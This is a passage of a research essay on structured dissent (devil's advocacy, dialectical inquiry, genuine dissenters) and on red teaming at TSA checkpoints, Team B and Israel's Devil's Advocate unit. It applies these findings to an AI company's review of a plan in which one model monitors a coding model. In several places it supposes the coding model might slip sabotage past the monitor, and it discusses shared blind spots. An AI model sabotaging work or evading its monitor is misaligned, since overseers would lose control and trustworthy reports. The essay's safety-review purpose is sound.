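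In both experiments, participants accepted their group's decision more readily under consensus, even though the managers' consensus decisions were worse. The MBA students in consensus groups were also more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. An AI company that judged its review process by asking staff how they felt about the meeting could therefore easily choose the least effective one. But it can't ignore their feelings, because engineers who don't accept a decision may not carry it out properly.

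The discomfort may depend on how the organisers run the debate. Chanin and Simko copied the 1986 design but used a business game instead of a case, and their participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus. Many found the debate exhilarating. The study was small, with four student groups and two manager groups per method.

Simko later tested the variant in which each side argues for the other side's plan. Undergraduates, MBA students and managers ran competing firms in a business game. Teams that swapped plans did about as well as teams using ordinary dialectical inquiry, and both did better than consensus teams. The teams that swapped also felt significantly less conflict. This suggests that people can get the benefit of a rival plan without having to defend their own. Simko did not test devil's advocacy, so we can't tell from his results whether the teams needed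 a rival plan at all.

### Experiments that favour devil's advocacy

Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, gave groups a case problem to solve using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or unchallenged expert advice. Some groups met in person and others communicated by computer. Devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than the other groups.

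The result for the number of alternatives is surprising, because dialectical inquiry guarantees a group a second option and so should have the advantage. Perhaps two complete plans make a problem look like a choice between them, as Cosier had feared, whereas a group that has only heard its plan criticized has to think of something else. In the coding example, a debate between automatic monitoring and human approval might distract everyone from a third possibility, such as preventing the coding model from accessing the most important systems.

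Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found that which method works better also depends on who is in the group. They gave 25 groups a complicated, ill-structured planning task and assigned each group one of the two methods. They formed each group from people who were all high or all low in cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to consider a problem from several angles at once.

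Devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to write their plans. Devil's advocacy groups made up of people with low cognitive complexity also wrote worse recommendations than the other groups, and their members participated less equally. One explanation is that a critic points out flaws in a group's plan without suggesting how to fix them. People who find it hard to see alternatives might do better with a rival plan to work from. There were only about six groups for each combination of method and cognitive complexity, so this pattern needs replication before anyone relies on it.

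Simko reports that Chanin and Shapiro found that teams using dialectical methods outperformed teams using devil's advocacy in business games. The result rests on profits rather than judges' ratings, but Chanin and Shapiro had developed their own version of dialectical inquiry, and researchers who believe in a method may teach it more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

### Combining the results

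The experiments have produced mixed findings. Schwenk (1989) pooled them in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* and concluded that neither method was better than the other, disagreeing with an earlier review of the same studies.

In a second meta-analysis, published in 1990, Schwenk also compared each method with unchallenged expert advice. Devil's advocacy beat the expert advice, but dialectical inquiry did not beat it on ill-structured tasks, the kind for which Mason and Mitroff had designed the method. Again, neither method beat the other.

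These results can all be true. Suppose, using invented figures, that devil's advocacy improves decisions by 0.4 standard deviations over expert advice and dialectical inquiry improves them by 0.2, with a margin of error of 0.3 on each estimate. Only devil's advocacy is clearly better than expert advice, but the 0.2 gap between the two methods is too small to tell apart from chance. Schwenk's results are a reason to choose devil's advocacy if a team can use only one method, since it has the better record against expert advice and takes less work, but they don't show that dialectical inquiry is useless.

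The averages also depend heavily on which experiments they include. By 1990, most of the published experiments had people read prepared documents, and many of the "dialectical inquiry" conditions contained no debate. Averaging the results from those conditions cannot show what effect debate would have had.

*The paradox of team conflict revisited* cites a 2012 meta-analysis of 95 samples by de Wit and colleagues, which found almost no relationship between how much teams disagreed about their work and how well they performed (correlation −0.01, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.04). Most teams disagree without following a procedure, so this isn't a test of either method. It does suggest that a manager who merely encourages people to argue more should not expect better plans.

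### Why field studies and experiments disagree

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published in the half-century after Mason's. The case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy. Fjermestad points to two differences that might explain the split. People in field studies take an active part in the debate, whereas many experimental participants only read its results. Managers also lead the process in field studies, but the experiments leave leadership out.

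Active participation can explain only some of the split, because dialectical inquiry doesn't always do better when groups do their own arguing. It produced the better assumptions in the 1986 experiment, but the two methods tied among Schweiger and colleagues' managers, and devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions in the groups that Stone and colleagues studied. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005) also found that, among groups that met online, those using dialectical inquiry made no more effective decisions than consensus groups, although they felt they had evaluated the problem in more depth.

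Leadership is a plausible explanation that these experiments can't test. At RMK, Mason chose which data to show and drew out the assumptions himself, and the executives had the authority to act on what they learned. Student groups have no experienced facilitator and no company to run. To test whether leadership matters, researchers would have to try each method in some groups with a trained leader and in others without one.

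The executives at RMK also believed in the plans they were defending, while participants in experiments usually oppose a plan because a researcher has told them to. A sincere opponent may be more persuasive. But organisations do not always have two sincere factions. An AI company whose engineers all support the monitoring plan would have to assign people to oppose it, which would make it more like the experiments than like RMK.

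The simplest explanation is that the two kinds of study tested different things. Simko notes that the early field researchers did not try to compare dialectical inquiry with other methods. They could report that executives found it useful, but not that the same executives would have found devil's advocacy less useful. So the field studies, which make up most of the evidence for dialectical inquiry, give little reason to prefer it to devil's advocacy.

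### What the judges were rating

Much of the argument for both methods rests on the "quality" of assumptions and recommendations. In the 1986 experiment, management academics judged quality by reading what each group had written. They had no list of false assumptions in the case study to check the groups' answers against.

A review group can help by identifying a key assumption. Suppose it writes, "This plan works only if the monitor and the coding model have different blind spots." An expert would probably rate that highly because it is specific and the whole plan depends on it, and the plan's authors can no longer overlook it. But the group has not yet found out whether the assumption is true, and it could still recommend going ahead. Another group might list ten sensible assumptions and miss this one, and a judge who had not thought of it either would have no reason to mark that group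 down.

Ratings of assumptions are therefore some evidence of how well groups notice flaws, but they don't measure recall and provide little evidence about false alarms. Good assumptions also don't guarantee a good decision. In the experiment by Stone and colleagues, the devil's advocacy groups had the best assumptions overall, yet some of them wrote the worst recommendations.

Case studies also make the task easier by supplying the information. Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledged that their participants got all of it from one source, whereas real decision makers have to work out what they need to know and where to find it. In a safety review, the proposal may leave out the crucial fact. If it doesn't mention that both models learned from the same data, a critic who reads only the proposal can question the monitor's reliability in general terms but may never find the specific reason to doubt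 it.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) used a task closer to this situation. Each team member had a different clue, and the team needed all the clues to identify the best solution. The researchers could therefore check each team's answer against the correct one. Teams often do badly on such tasks because they don't share or properly consider what only one member knows. At the AI company, one engineer might know where the monitor's training data came from and another where the coding model's came from, with neither realising that the two facts together undermine the plan.

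Waddell and colleagues found that teams using devil's advocacy made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely. The devil's advocacy teams also had more personal friction, which Waddell and colleagues thought could make a good solution harder to carry out. Earlier experiments with similar techniques suggest that the benefit may shrink when the best answer is harder to uncover. The study did not test dialectical inquiry, which involves building a rival plan, so it is unclear whether that would have brought out more of the clues.

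## Does the critic have to believe the criticism?

In three experiments, critics who believed their criticism did more than assigned critics to get people thinking beyond their first opinion or looking for evidence against it. But an organisation often has to choose between an assigned critic and no critic, and most of the evidence on that choice favours the assigned critic.

### The same words from two kinds of critic

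Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted devil's advocacy for years before she tested it. She describes her two experiments, both published in 2001, in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, people in groups of four sat behind partitions and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, and all of them initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then read arguments that seemed to come from the other three but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. Depending on the group, the third either agreed too or argued for a much higher award. The arguments for the higher award were the same whether they were presented as a sincere opinion or as a response to the experimenter's request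 for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Researchers counted the thoughts and noted whether each was original or a paraphrase, and which side it favoured. People who had faced a genuine dissenter had the most original thoughts and considered both sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their initial position. According to the experiment's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, genuine dissent was also better at changing people's attitudes.

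Perhaps participants reacted badly to the advocate because they didn't know what the advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer. One member was an accomplice who typed the same scripted objections in every group. Some participants took her for a genuine dissenter. Others knew the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Of these, some didn't know her real view, some knew she disagreed with the script, and some knew she agreed with it.

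Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could, and researchers scored their number and quality. People who had faced the genuine dissenter did better on both than people who had faced any of the three devil's advocates, and the advocate's real view made no difference.

An advocate who agreed with the script did no better than one who disagreed with it, once the others knew that she was speaking on request. Nemeth suggests that role-playing doesn't show the courage of real dissent, and that people engage less with someone they have no hope of persuading. If Nemeth is right, an AI company could make a good critic less effective by appointing her its official devil's advocate.

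Nemeth's account gives no sample sizes. This matters most for the comparison of the three kinds of advocate, because a small experiment could easily miss a modest difference between them.

Neither experiment counted flaws. The injury case had no correct award, so a thought defending a low one may have been sound. Listing more solutions to a management problem is also different from finding more flaws in a plan. Because the critics in both experiments followed a script, they couldn't answer a weak defence or ask a follow-up question, as a critic in a real meeting could.

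### Looking for the other side's evidence

Groups that have settled on a plan tend to look for information that supports it. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether genuine dissent or devil's advocacy reduces this bias. They put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually favoured the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

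A group member who really disagreed did more to prevent a one-sided search than a devil's advocate did. The experiment had 67 groups of working adults rather than students, or about 17 groups for each combination if the researchers divided them evenly.

Confidence explained part of the result. A group with a real dissenter is presumably less sure of itself, and so more willing to read the other side's arguments. This makes the evidence on premortems look slightly better, because a drop in confidence might lead a team to look for flaws. A confident team reviewing the monitor might ask for more examples of attacks it caught, whereas a team with doubts might ask what data the two models were trained on.

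### The hidden-profile task

Looking at more evidence is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Researchers can test whether it does with a hidden-profile task like the one Waddell and colleagues used, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling what each member alone knows.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, had groups of three students choose a pilot for an airline. There were four candidates, each with ten strengths and weaknesses, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or being a know-it-all. Each student read only six of the ten facts about each candidate:

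| | What each member read | What the group knew in total |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate C** | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| **Candidates A, B and D (each)** | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

All three members read the same four strengths of candidate A, but each read a different two of A's six weaknesses. The same was true of B and D. For candidate C, all three read the same three weaknesses and the same single strength, and the researchers divided the other six strengths among them.

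If we subtract weaknesses from strengths, C scores 0 and the others score 2 on the facts that each member has. On the group's pooled facts, C scores 4 and the others score −2. In trial runs, 11 per cent of students who read one member's share of the facts chose C, compared with 87 per cent of those who read all the facts.

In the experiment, students memorised their facts and recorded which candidate they preferred. The researchers then formed groups based on those preferences and told them that members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best. Each group had to reach a unanimous decision.

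| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the right pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all preferred wrong candidates | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the right candidate | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

The second row is the most surprising, because disagreement seems to have helped even when everyone was wrong. If so, a sincere critic can improve a safety review with a mistaken objection. Suppose an engineer argues that the monitor will raise more alerts than anyone can read. She may be wrong, but a colleague might answer her by describing how the team trained the monitor, and someone else might recognise the training data.

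This is also the weakest result in the table. If one more of the groups that agreed had chosen the right pilot, the difference between the first two rows would not have been statistically significant. The result went the other way in 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced this kind of task. Groups designed to disagree solved it 12 per cent of the time, and groups designed to agree solved it 24 per cent of the time. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment didn't create enough disagreement. Stasser and Titus gave people information meant to produce particular preferences, but at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended combination of preferences.

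The benefit of having one member who favours the right answer is much clearer, though dissent may not explain all of it. The researchers could not randomly assign students to prefer candidate C, and those who preferred C despite seeing a misleading set of facts may have been better judges in other ways too.

The amount of disagreement made no difference to the decisions. Groups split two to one chose the right pilot 44 per cent of the time, and groups in which all three members preferred different candidates did so 43 per cent of the time.

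### Why disagreement helped

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed the discussions. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts instead of 54 per cent. In one group that agreed, nobody mentioned any facts. The members told each other whom they preferred, found they had the same favourite, and chose that candidate.

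Groups that disagreed also repeated facts about twice as often as groups that agreed, but they had less of a preference for shared facts, which every member already knew. The researchers scored this preference from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means a group repeated shared and unshared facts equally often and a higher score means it favoured shared ones. Groups that agreed scored 0.64 and groups that disagreed scored 0.54.

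As a result, groups discussed candidate C more. They mentioned 46 per cent of the facts about C when everyone agreed, 58 per cent when members disagreed but nobody favoured C, and 77 per cent when somebody favoured C. In the researchers' analysis, this extra discussion accounted for the better decisions, and the amount of discussion mattered more than how balanced it was. In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) similarly concluded that groups fail at these tasks because they pool too little information, rather than because they favour information that everyone has.

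This limits what dissent can do for a safety review, because the disagreements brought out only facts that somebody in the room already knew.

### Can an assigned critic do the same?

Managers can't always put together a group of people who disagree, so Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, tried to produce the same benefit by assigning positions. They had 28 groups of three students make four decisions. The first three were hidden-profile tasks with three options. In half the groups, each member had to argue for one option for three minutes, then for another, then for the third. This is closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy because everyone argues for an alternative, but all the dissent is assigned.

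Groups that used the procedure did mention more of the facts, 60 per cent compared with 53 per cent in free discussion. With practice, they also got better at raising facts that only one member knew, mentioning 37 per cent of them in the first task and 49 per cent in the fourth.

Their decisions were not significantly better. Across both kinds of group, only 7 per cent of the hidden-profile decisions were right, compared with about 33 per cent expected from guessing. Groups nearly always chose the option most members had preferred at the start, and no group found the right answer unless at least one member already favoured it. With 14 groups for each procedure, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement. But with so few right decisions, the procedure probably did not come close to solving the problem.

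The members voiced more, but they didn't accept what they heard. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had found a likely reason in an earlier experiment. People formed a preference from partial information, then read the record of a fictitious discussion that included all the facts. Most kept their original preference, and they judged facts that supported it more credible and more important. Most people who read the same record without first forming a preference chose correctly.

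This may be why all 19 groups with full information chose the right pilot, since their members had all the facts before they took a position. The AI company could therefore take the easy precaution of circulating everything its engineers know about both models before it asks anyone whether the monitoring plan is safe enough.

By contrast, the assigned critics in Waddell and colleagues' study improved decisions on a hidden-profile task, a murder mystery. According to Roberto's *Devil's Advocates* (2012), the researchers asked one member of each group to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently.

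Two differences might explain why this worked when rotating advocacy did not. Waddell's advocates asked questions instead of promoting an option, which can bring out a clue without requiring anyone to change sides. The students in the 2006 experiment may also have started further from the right answer, because in 76 per cent of their hidden-profile tasks all three members initially favoured the worst option. Neither explanation is certain, partly because nobody observed what Waddell's advocates did. Roberto says that in other research he found advocates more effective when they encouraged people to explore new options than when they only criticised existing ones.

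Assigned and genuine dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation, the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put more money into it. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Some groups had members who initially disagreed, and some had a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in groups that had both.

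The advocate's role may have made it easier for the real dissenter to keep objecting, or the real disagreement may have given the advocate arguments to use. The experiment measured something close to uptake, because a group that stops escalating has changed its decision. But a group can also make a mistake by abandoning a course too early.

### Does devil's advocacy backfire?

In Spirituality & Health, Nemeth argues that devil's advocacy works less well than genuine dissent and even appears to do the opposite of what its users want, because people who face an advocate "seem to be convincing themselves that they were right all along".

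Her first experiment partly supports this, but she describes comparing a devil's advocate with a genuine dissenter. People might defend their position more strongly against an advocate than against a dissenter, yet still think no worse than they would with no critic. In her second experiment, the advocates did not significantly change the number or quality of solutions, so they failed to help, but this doesn't show that they did harm.

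Studies of decisions are more favourable to assigned critics. Waddell and colleagues found a benefit, as did Schwenk's meta-analysis when it compared devil's advocacy with unchallenged expert advice. In the University of Pennsylvania student thesis *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, Kasi (2018) put 148 people into groups of four and gave them Lost at Sea, an exercise in which people rank salvaged items by how useful they would be for survival. Groups with a devil's advocate gave more accurate answers than groups without one.

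These results don't necessarily contradict Nemeth's, because she measured what individuals thought and proposed after reading scripted objections. An advocate could make colleagues more defensive and still get them to mention a fact they would otherwise have left out. In a hidden-profile task, that fact might change the decision.

The risk of backfiring still matters in a safety review. If engineers respond to an advocate by thinking of better arguments for the monitor, their safety case will become more persuasive without the monitor becoming any safer.

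Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either of Nemeth's experiments since 2010. Kasi and Waddell and colleagues compared an assigned critic with no critic, so their results can't show whether a genuine critic would have done better. The evidence for genuine dissent therefore comes largely from experiments from 2001 to 2006, though two separate research groups ran them and the results generally agree.

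### Finding people who disagree

A manager can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but may be able to find someone who already does. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did this by having people record their preferences privately before any discussion. An AI company could ask its engineers to write down whether they would approve the monitoring plan, then invite some of those who said no to join the review. Nemeth's second experiment is a reason to make clear to everyone else that these doubters are giving their own opinions rather than playing a part.

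If none of the engineers has doubts, the company can look for critics elsewhere. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters. It argues that appointed dissenters have little to gain from challenging the majority forcefully, so they often don't. Nemeth's experiments could not detect this lack of effort because their scripts gave genuine and assigned critics the same arguments. The gap between the two may therefore be wider in real meetings.

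The Catholic Church has tried both assigned critics and critics who believe their criticism. It abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, but it later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her sainthood. The Church heard his objections and decided they were irrelevant. Nemeth suspects he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully, but there is no way to check.

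### The cost in personal conflict

Assigning someone the role of critic is supposed to make criticism less personal, since everyone knows the critic is following instructions. It doesn't always work, as the friction in Waddell and colleagues' devil's advocacy groups shows. In Kasi's experiment, members of groups with an advocate felt less cohesive, though they trusted each other no less. Kasi suggests that the method may suit one-off groups better than groups that have to keep working together. Popular Science's *Does playing devil’s advocate do more harm than good?* reports that the role can have bad psychological effects on both the critic and the people criticised.

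Teams with more personal conflict tend to perform worse. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* combines results from 268 samples of teams, and its *Online Appendix* gives the correlations with performance as −0.09 for disagreement about the work and −0.28 for personal conflict. Failing teams may also start to quarrel, so these figures don't show that the conflict caused the poor performance. They suggest that a manager should worry more about whether disagreement turns personal than about how much a team disagrees.

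*Conflict in intensive care units*, a 2026 medical review, similarly finds that the benefits of disagreement about the work appear mainly in teams where it rarely leads to personal conflict, in senior teams, and in studies that measure the quality of a particular decision rather than general efficiency. A safety review is meant to improve a particular decision, so it may gain more from disagreement than most teamwork does.

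None of these experiments compared how much assigned and genuine critics suffer personally for criticizing. The genuine critic could easily be worse off, because colleagues can't attribute the objections to an assigned role. One way to spare people the job is to give it to a machine, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, for groups where some members had more power than others.

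A team can also try to make dissent more welcome. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* finds that dissent can bring more intellectual benefit when the group has an accepting climate, and suggests training groups in ground rules that encourage one. Waddell and colleagues recommend devil's advocacy only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking and constructive conflict. But a team without those norms is also less likely to hear objections from anyone else.

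## What has red teaming achieved in armies, intelligence agencies and security testing?

Red teams have produced their clearest results by attacking real systems, such as airport checkpoints, although organizations have not always fixed the weaknesses these attacks exposed. When red teams have argued against an intelligence assessment, they have sometimes been ignored despite being right, and have sometimes influenced others with conclusions that were wrong.

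### Arguing against a plan or trying to defeat it

A red team reviewing the AI company's monitoring plan could argue that the monitor and the coding model share blind spots, or try to get sabotage past the monitor, as researchers have done with other AI defences. A successful attack would be harder to dismiss than the argument.

A test also gives clearer evidence because the team decides beforehand what counts as success. False alarms are rare, and the company can repeat the test after a repair to see whether fewer attacks succeed.

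However, a test covers only the attacks the team thinks of. If 70 attempts all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below about 4 per cent, but a different kind of attack might work every time. Many questions can't be tested this way. For example, an intelligence agency has to rely on argument to judge whether an enemy intends to attack.

### Weapons through airport checkpoints

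In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through US airport checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA.

Seventy attempts is a small sample, but chance alone can't explain such a bad result. If the attempts were typical of what these investigators could do, the true failure rate was probably above 85 per cent. This doesn't show that screeners miss 96 per cent of the weapons that passengers bring to airports, because the investigators deliberately hid theirs, unlike a passenger who has forgotten a pocketknife.

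Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, reassigned the TSA's acting head on the day the findings became public, and ordered officials to retrain screeners and retest the scanning equipment. Two years later, ABC News reported that investigators had run another round of tests and that the failure rate was around 80 per cent. That may be an improvement, although the two rounds may not have been equally difficult.

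The TSA also has its own covert testers, and their findings fared worse. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed what had happened to nine vulnerabilities that these testers had referred for repair since 2015. By September 2018, the TSA's process for fixing such problems had not formally resolved any of them. In some cases officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. The auditors partly blamed a lack of deadlines.

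### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), let panels of outside experts examine the same secret intelligence on the Soviet Union that government analysts were using. The exercise became known as Team B. Its most influential panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the analysts had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions, partly because they assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

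That criticism was reasonable, since this kind of mirroring is a common mistake, but the panel made serious mistakes of its own. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. No discovery could disprove a threat if a lack of evidence can count in its favour.

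The critics were genuine dissenters who believed what they were saying. According to the panel's own report, the organisers had deliberately picked people who took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The Senate's intelligence committee reviewed the exercise in 1978 and criticised the choice of members from only one side of the debate. Genuine dissenters may get other people to think harder, but they can still be wrong.

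Team B easily got attention for its conclusions. Newspapers had reported them by the end of 1976, and that year's official estimate took a darker view of Soviet aims than earlier ones had, though people still disagree about how much of the change was due to Team B. Pipes later joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff. Team B's criticism reached people who were already inclined to agree with it, and getting criticism accepted is good only if the criticism is correct.

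### Israel's official dissenters

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel after the head of Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, had told ministers that war was not coming. Bar-Joseph's *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures") describes disagreement among Aman's analysts, one of whom, Albert Sudai, spent a week trying to convince people that war was imminent. Aman's chief left the disagreement out when he briefed the cabinet.

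Aman later set up a unit to argue against the agency's assessments. It is called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "on the contrary", but is better known as the Devil's Advocate unit. It is a red team only in the broad sense, because its members argue with analysts and don't test anything.

By 2023 the unit was tiny. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the American Institute for Defense Analyses, lists its staff as one civilian and a small number of reservists. All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* instead reports that it had two officers, who could challenge only the assessments of Aman's research division.

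At the time, Israel's leaders believed that Hamas, which governed Gaza, wanted quiet and was afraid of Israeli retaliation. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head challenged this belief four times in a week:

- On 21 September he sent a written note to senior decision makers in the army and the government.
- On 26 September he sent them another, and made the same argument in a speech at an annual intelligence meeting.
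- On 27 September he repeated it at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. On 7 October, Hamas fighters invaded southern Israel, killed more than a thousand people and took more than 200 hostages.

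The warning was right about the most important point, but less specific than it now seems. A "confrontation" could have meant rocket fire, and the published account does not include a date or a prediction of a mass invasion, so a general could have accepted the argument and still prepared for the wrong attack. The account rests on a letter that the unit's head wrote in December, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right. But he said that many people had received his notes, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

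Bar-Joseph writes that, as far as is known, nobody of middle or senior rank questioned the belief that Hamas was deterred. This seems to conflict with the four warnings. Perhaps he did not count an officer whose job was to disagree. If the generals discounted the officer for the same reason, this would be a real-world example of what Nemeth found in her experiments, where people discounted a critic who was speaking on request.

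But officers also ignored people who disagreed without being told to. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large ground attack and named it "Jericho Wall". Hanauer and Connell quote a sergeant in signals intelligence who warned officers that Hamas was practising the plan. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." According to Bar-Joseph, another member of the intelligence staff responsible for Gaza noticed this too, about two months before the attack. The division's intelligence officer called a large attack "not serious" and didn't mention the possibility when the army's chief of staff visited a month later.

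Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger Devil's Advocate unit would have made a difference, because the leaders "were unwilling to be persuaded". They write that no senior commander is known to have asked for a sceptical review of the intelligence on Gaza until the early morning of 7 October, a few hours before the invasion.

They suggest that Aman could have war-gamed the Jericho Wall plan to check whether it was really beyond Hamas's abilities. A war game is still partly an argument, since somebody has to decide what happens when the two sides meet. But it would have replaced the vague question of what Hamas wanted with more specific ones, such as how long the border defences would last.

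Aman has since decided to enlarge the unit. All Israel News reports that a brigadier general will lead it and that it will be able to challenge every part of the directorate. The critics will have more rank and a wider remit, but that will not necessarily make anyone act on what they say.

### Why some warnings lead to action

Senior rank helps a warning get acted on, as an episode two weeks before the 1973 war shows. At a meeting of the general staff, Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, learned that Syrian forces were gathering near Israeli villages on the Golan Heights. Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, had not given him a correct forecast, but he could raise the alarm without anyone's permission. Bar-Joseph recounts that Dayan called the possible loss of even two or three villages an unprecedented catastrophe, and the army began sending reinforcements straight away. When the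 war started, it had 188 tanks on the Golan instead of the usual 77.

*Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) notes that in 1973 a senior figure had promoted an alternative view for months. Nobody with comparable authority did so in 2023, when, according to the same paper, more powerful people overruled the dissenters.

Access to decision makers also matters, but it is not enough. In the Gaza division, a single officer could stop a warning from reaching the chief of staff. The head of the Devil's Advocate unit addressed the head of military intelligence in person, but this made no difference.

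Repeated warnings make the next one less convincing, even when the earlier ones were well founded. In April 1973, Israel's spies reported that Egypt and Syria planned to attack in mid-May. The spies were right about the plan, but Syria asked for a delay. Bar-Joseph writes that when no war came, analysts at Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, became even more confident that Egypt would not attack.

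An official dissenter has an extra problem if it must object to everything, because the fact that it objected doesn't help a general decide which assessments to doubt. All Israel News describes the unit's job as always presenting a view opposed to the accepted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts make 100 assessments and 5 are wrong. A unit that objects to all 100 catches all 5 errors, but its other 95 objections are false alarms. A general who ignores the unit every time will be right 95 times out of 100.

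Now suppose the unit can also agree, and objects to only 20 assessments, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones. When it objects, there is a 20 per cent chance that the analysts are wrong, instead of 5 per cent. The unit misses one error, but its objections are worth a general's time. A company that appoints a permanent critic should therefore let the critic agree with a plan.

The form of a warning probably matters too. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* reports the view of a former head of the Devil's Advocate unit that a strategic warning has to draw on all available sources, not on a few raw reports. Junior staff who noticed Hamas's preparations often passed on single observations, which were easy to explain away.

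Someone also has to be responsible for answering a red team's findings. The Times of Israel mentions no reply to the unit's two notes, and a reader who did nothing would not have had to explain why. US agencies normally have to respond in writing to an inspector general's recommendations. The inspector general's airport tests brought a quick response, while the problems that the TSA's own testers reported remained in a process without deadlines. This comparison is suggestive at best, because only the inspector general's results were on the national news, which could also explain the quick response.

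Even a formal inquiry may not get an organisation to change. Roll describes five Israeli commissions and review teams, the first in 1963, that examined how the country's intelligence agencies divide their work. Several wanted other bodies to balance Aman's dominance over assessments. Governments left most of the advice unimplemented, which Roll attributes mainly to inertia, Aman's opposition and politicians' lack of interest.

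### The cases that nobody writes about

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often red teams succeed. Historians have studied the Devil's Advocate unit's warnings because Hamas attacked. If the army had listened and reinforced the border, Hamas might have called off the attack. The warnings would then have looked like false alarms, and few people outside Israel would have heard of the unit.

The record also leaves out most warnings that officials were right to ignore. Judging the unit fairly would require a list of all its objections over about fifty years, including the ones that were wrong. Without that list, four accurate warnings in one week could reflect either good judgement or a habit of disagreeing.

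Airport tests are less vulnerable to this problem because investigators count their failures as well as their successes. But the public learned of the 2015 and 2017 results through the press, which would have had much less reason to report a round of tests in which screeners caught nearly everything.

### What agencies know about their own techniques

Intelligence agencies could have tracked whether their methods work instead of relying on famous cases, but US agencies have made little effort to do so. Since 2004, US law has required analysts to use structured techniques, which include devil's advocacy and red teaming.

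In 2016, Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, examined 63 intelligence papers in three small samples:

| Papers | Number examined | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

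Of the 18 papers that used a technique, most described alternative futures or listed warning signs. Only one used opposing teams, as the CIA had done in 1976, and it did not say whether the teams really disagreed or were arguing assigned positions. Another used an exercise much like a premortem.

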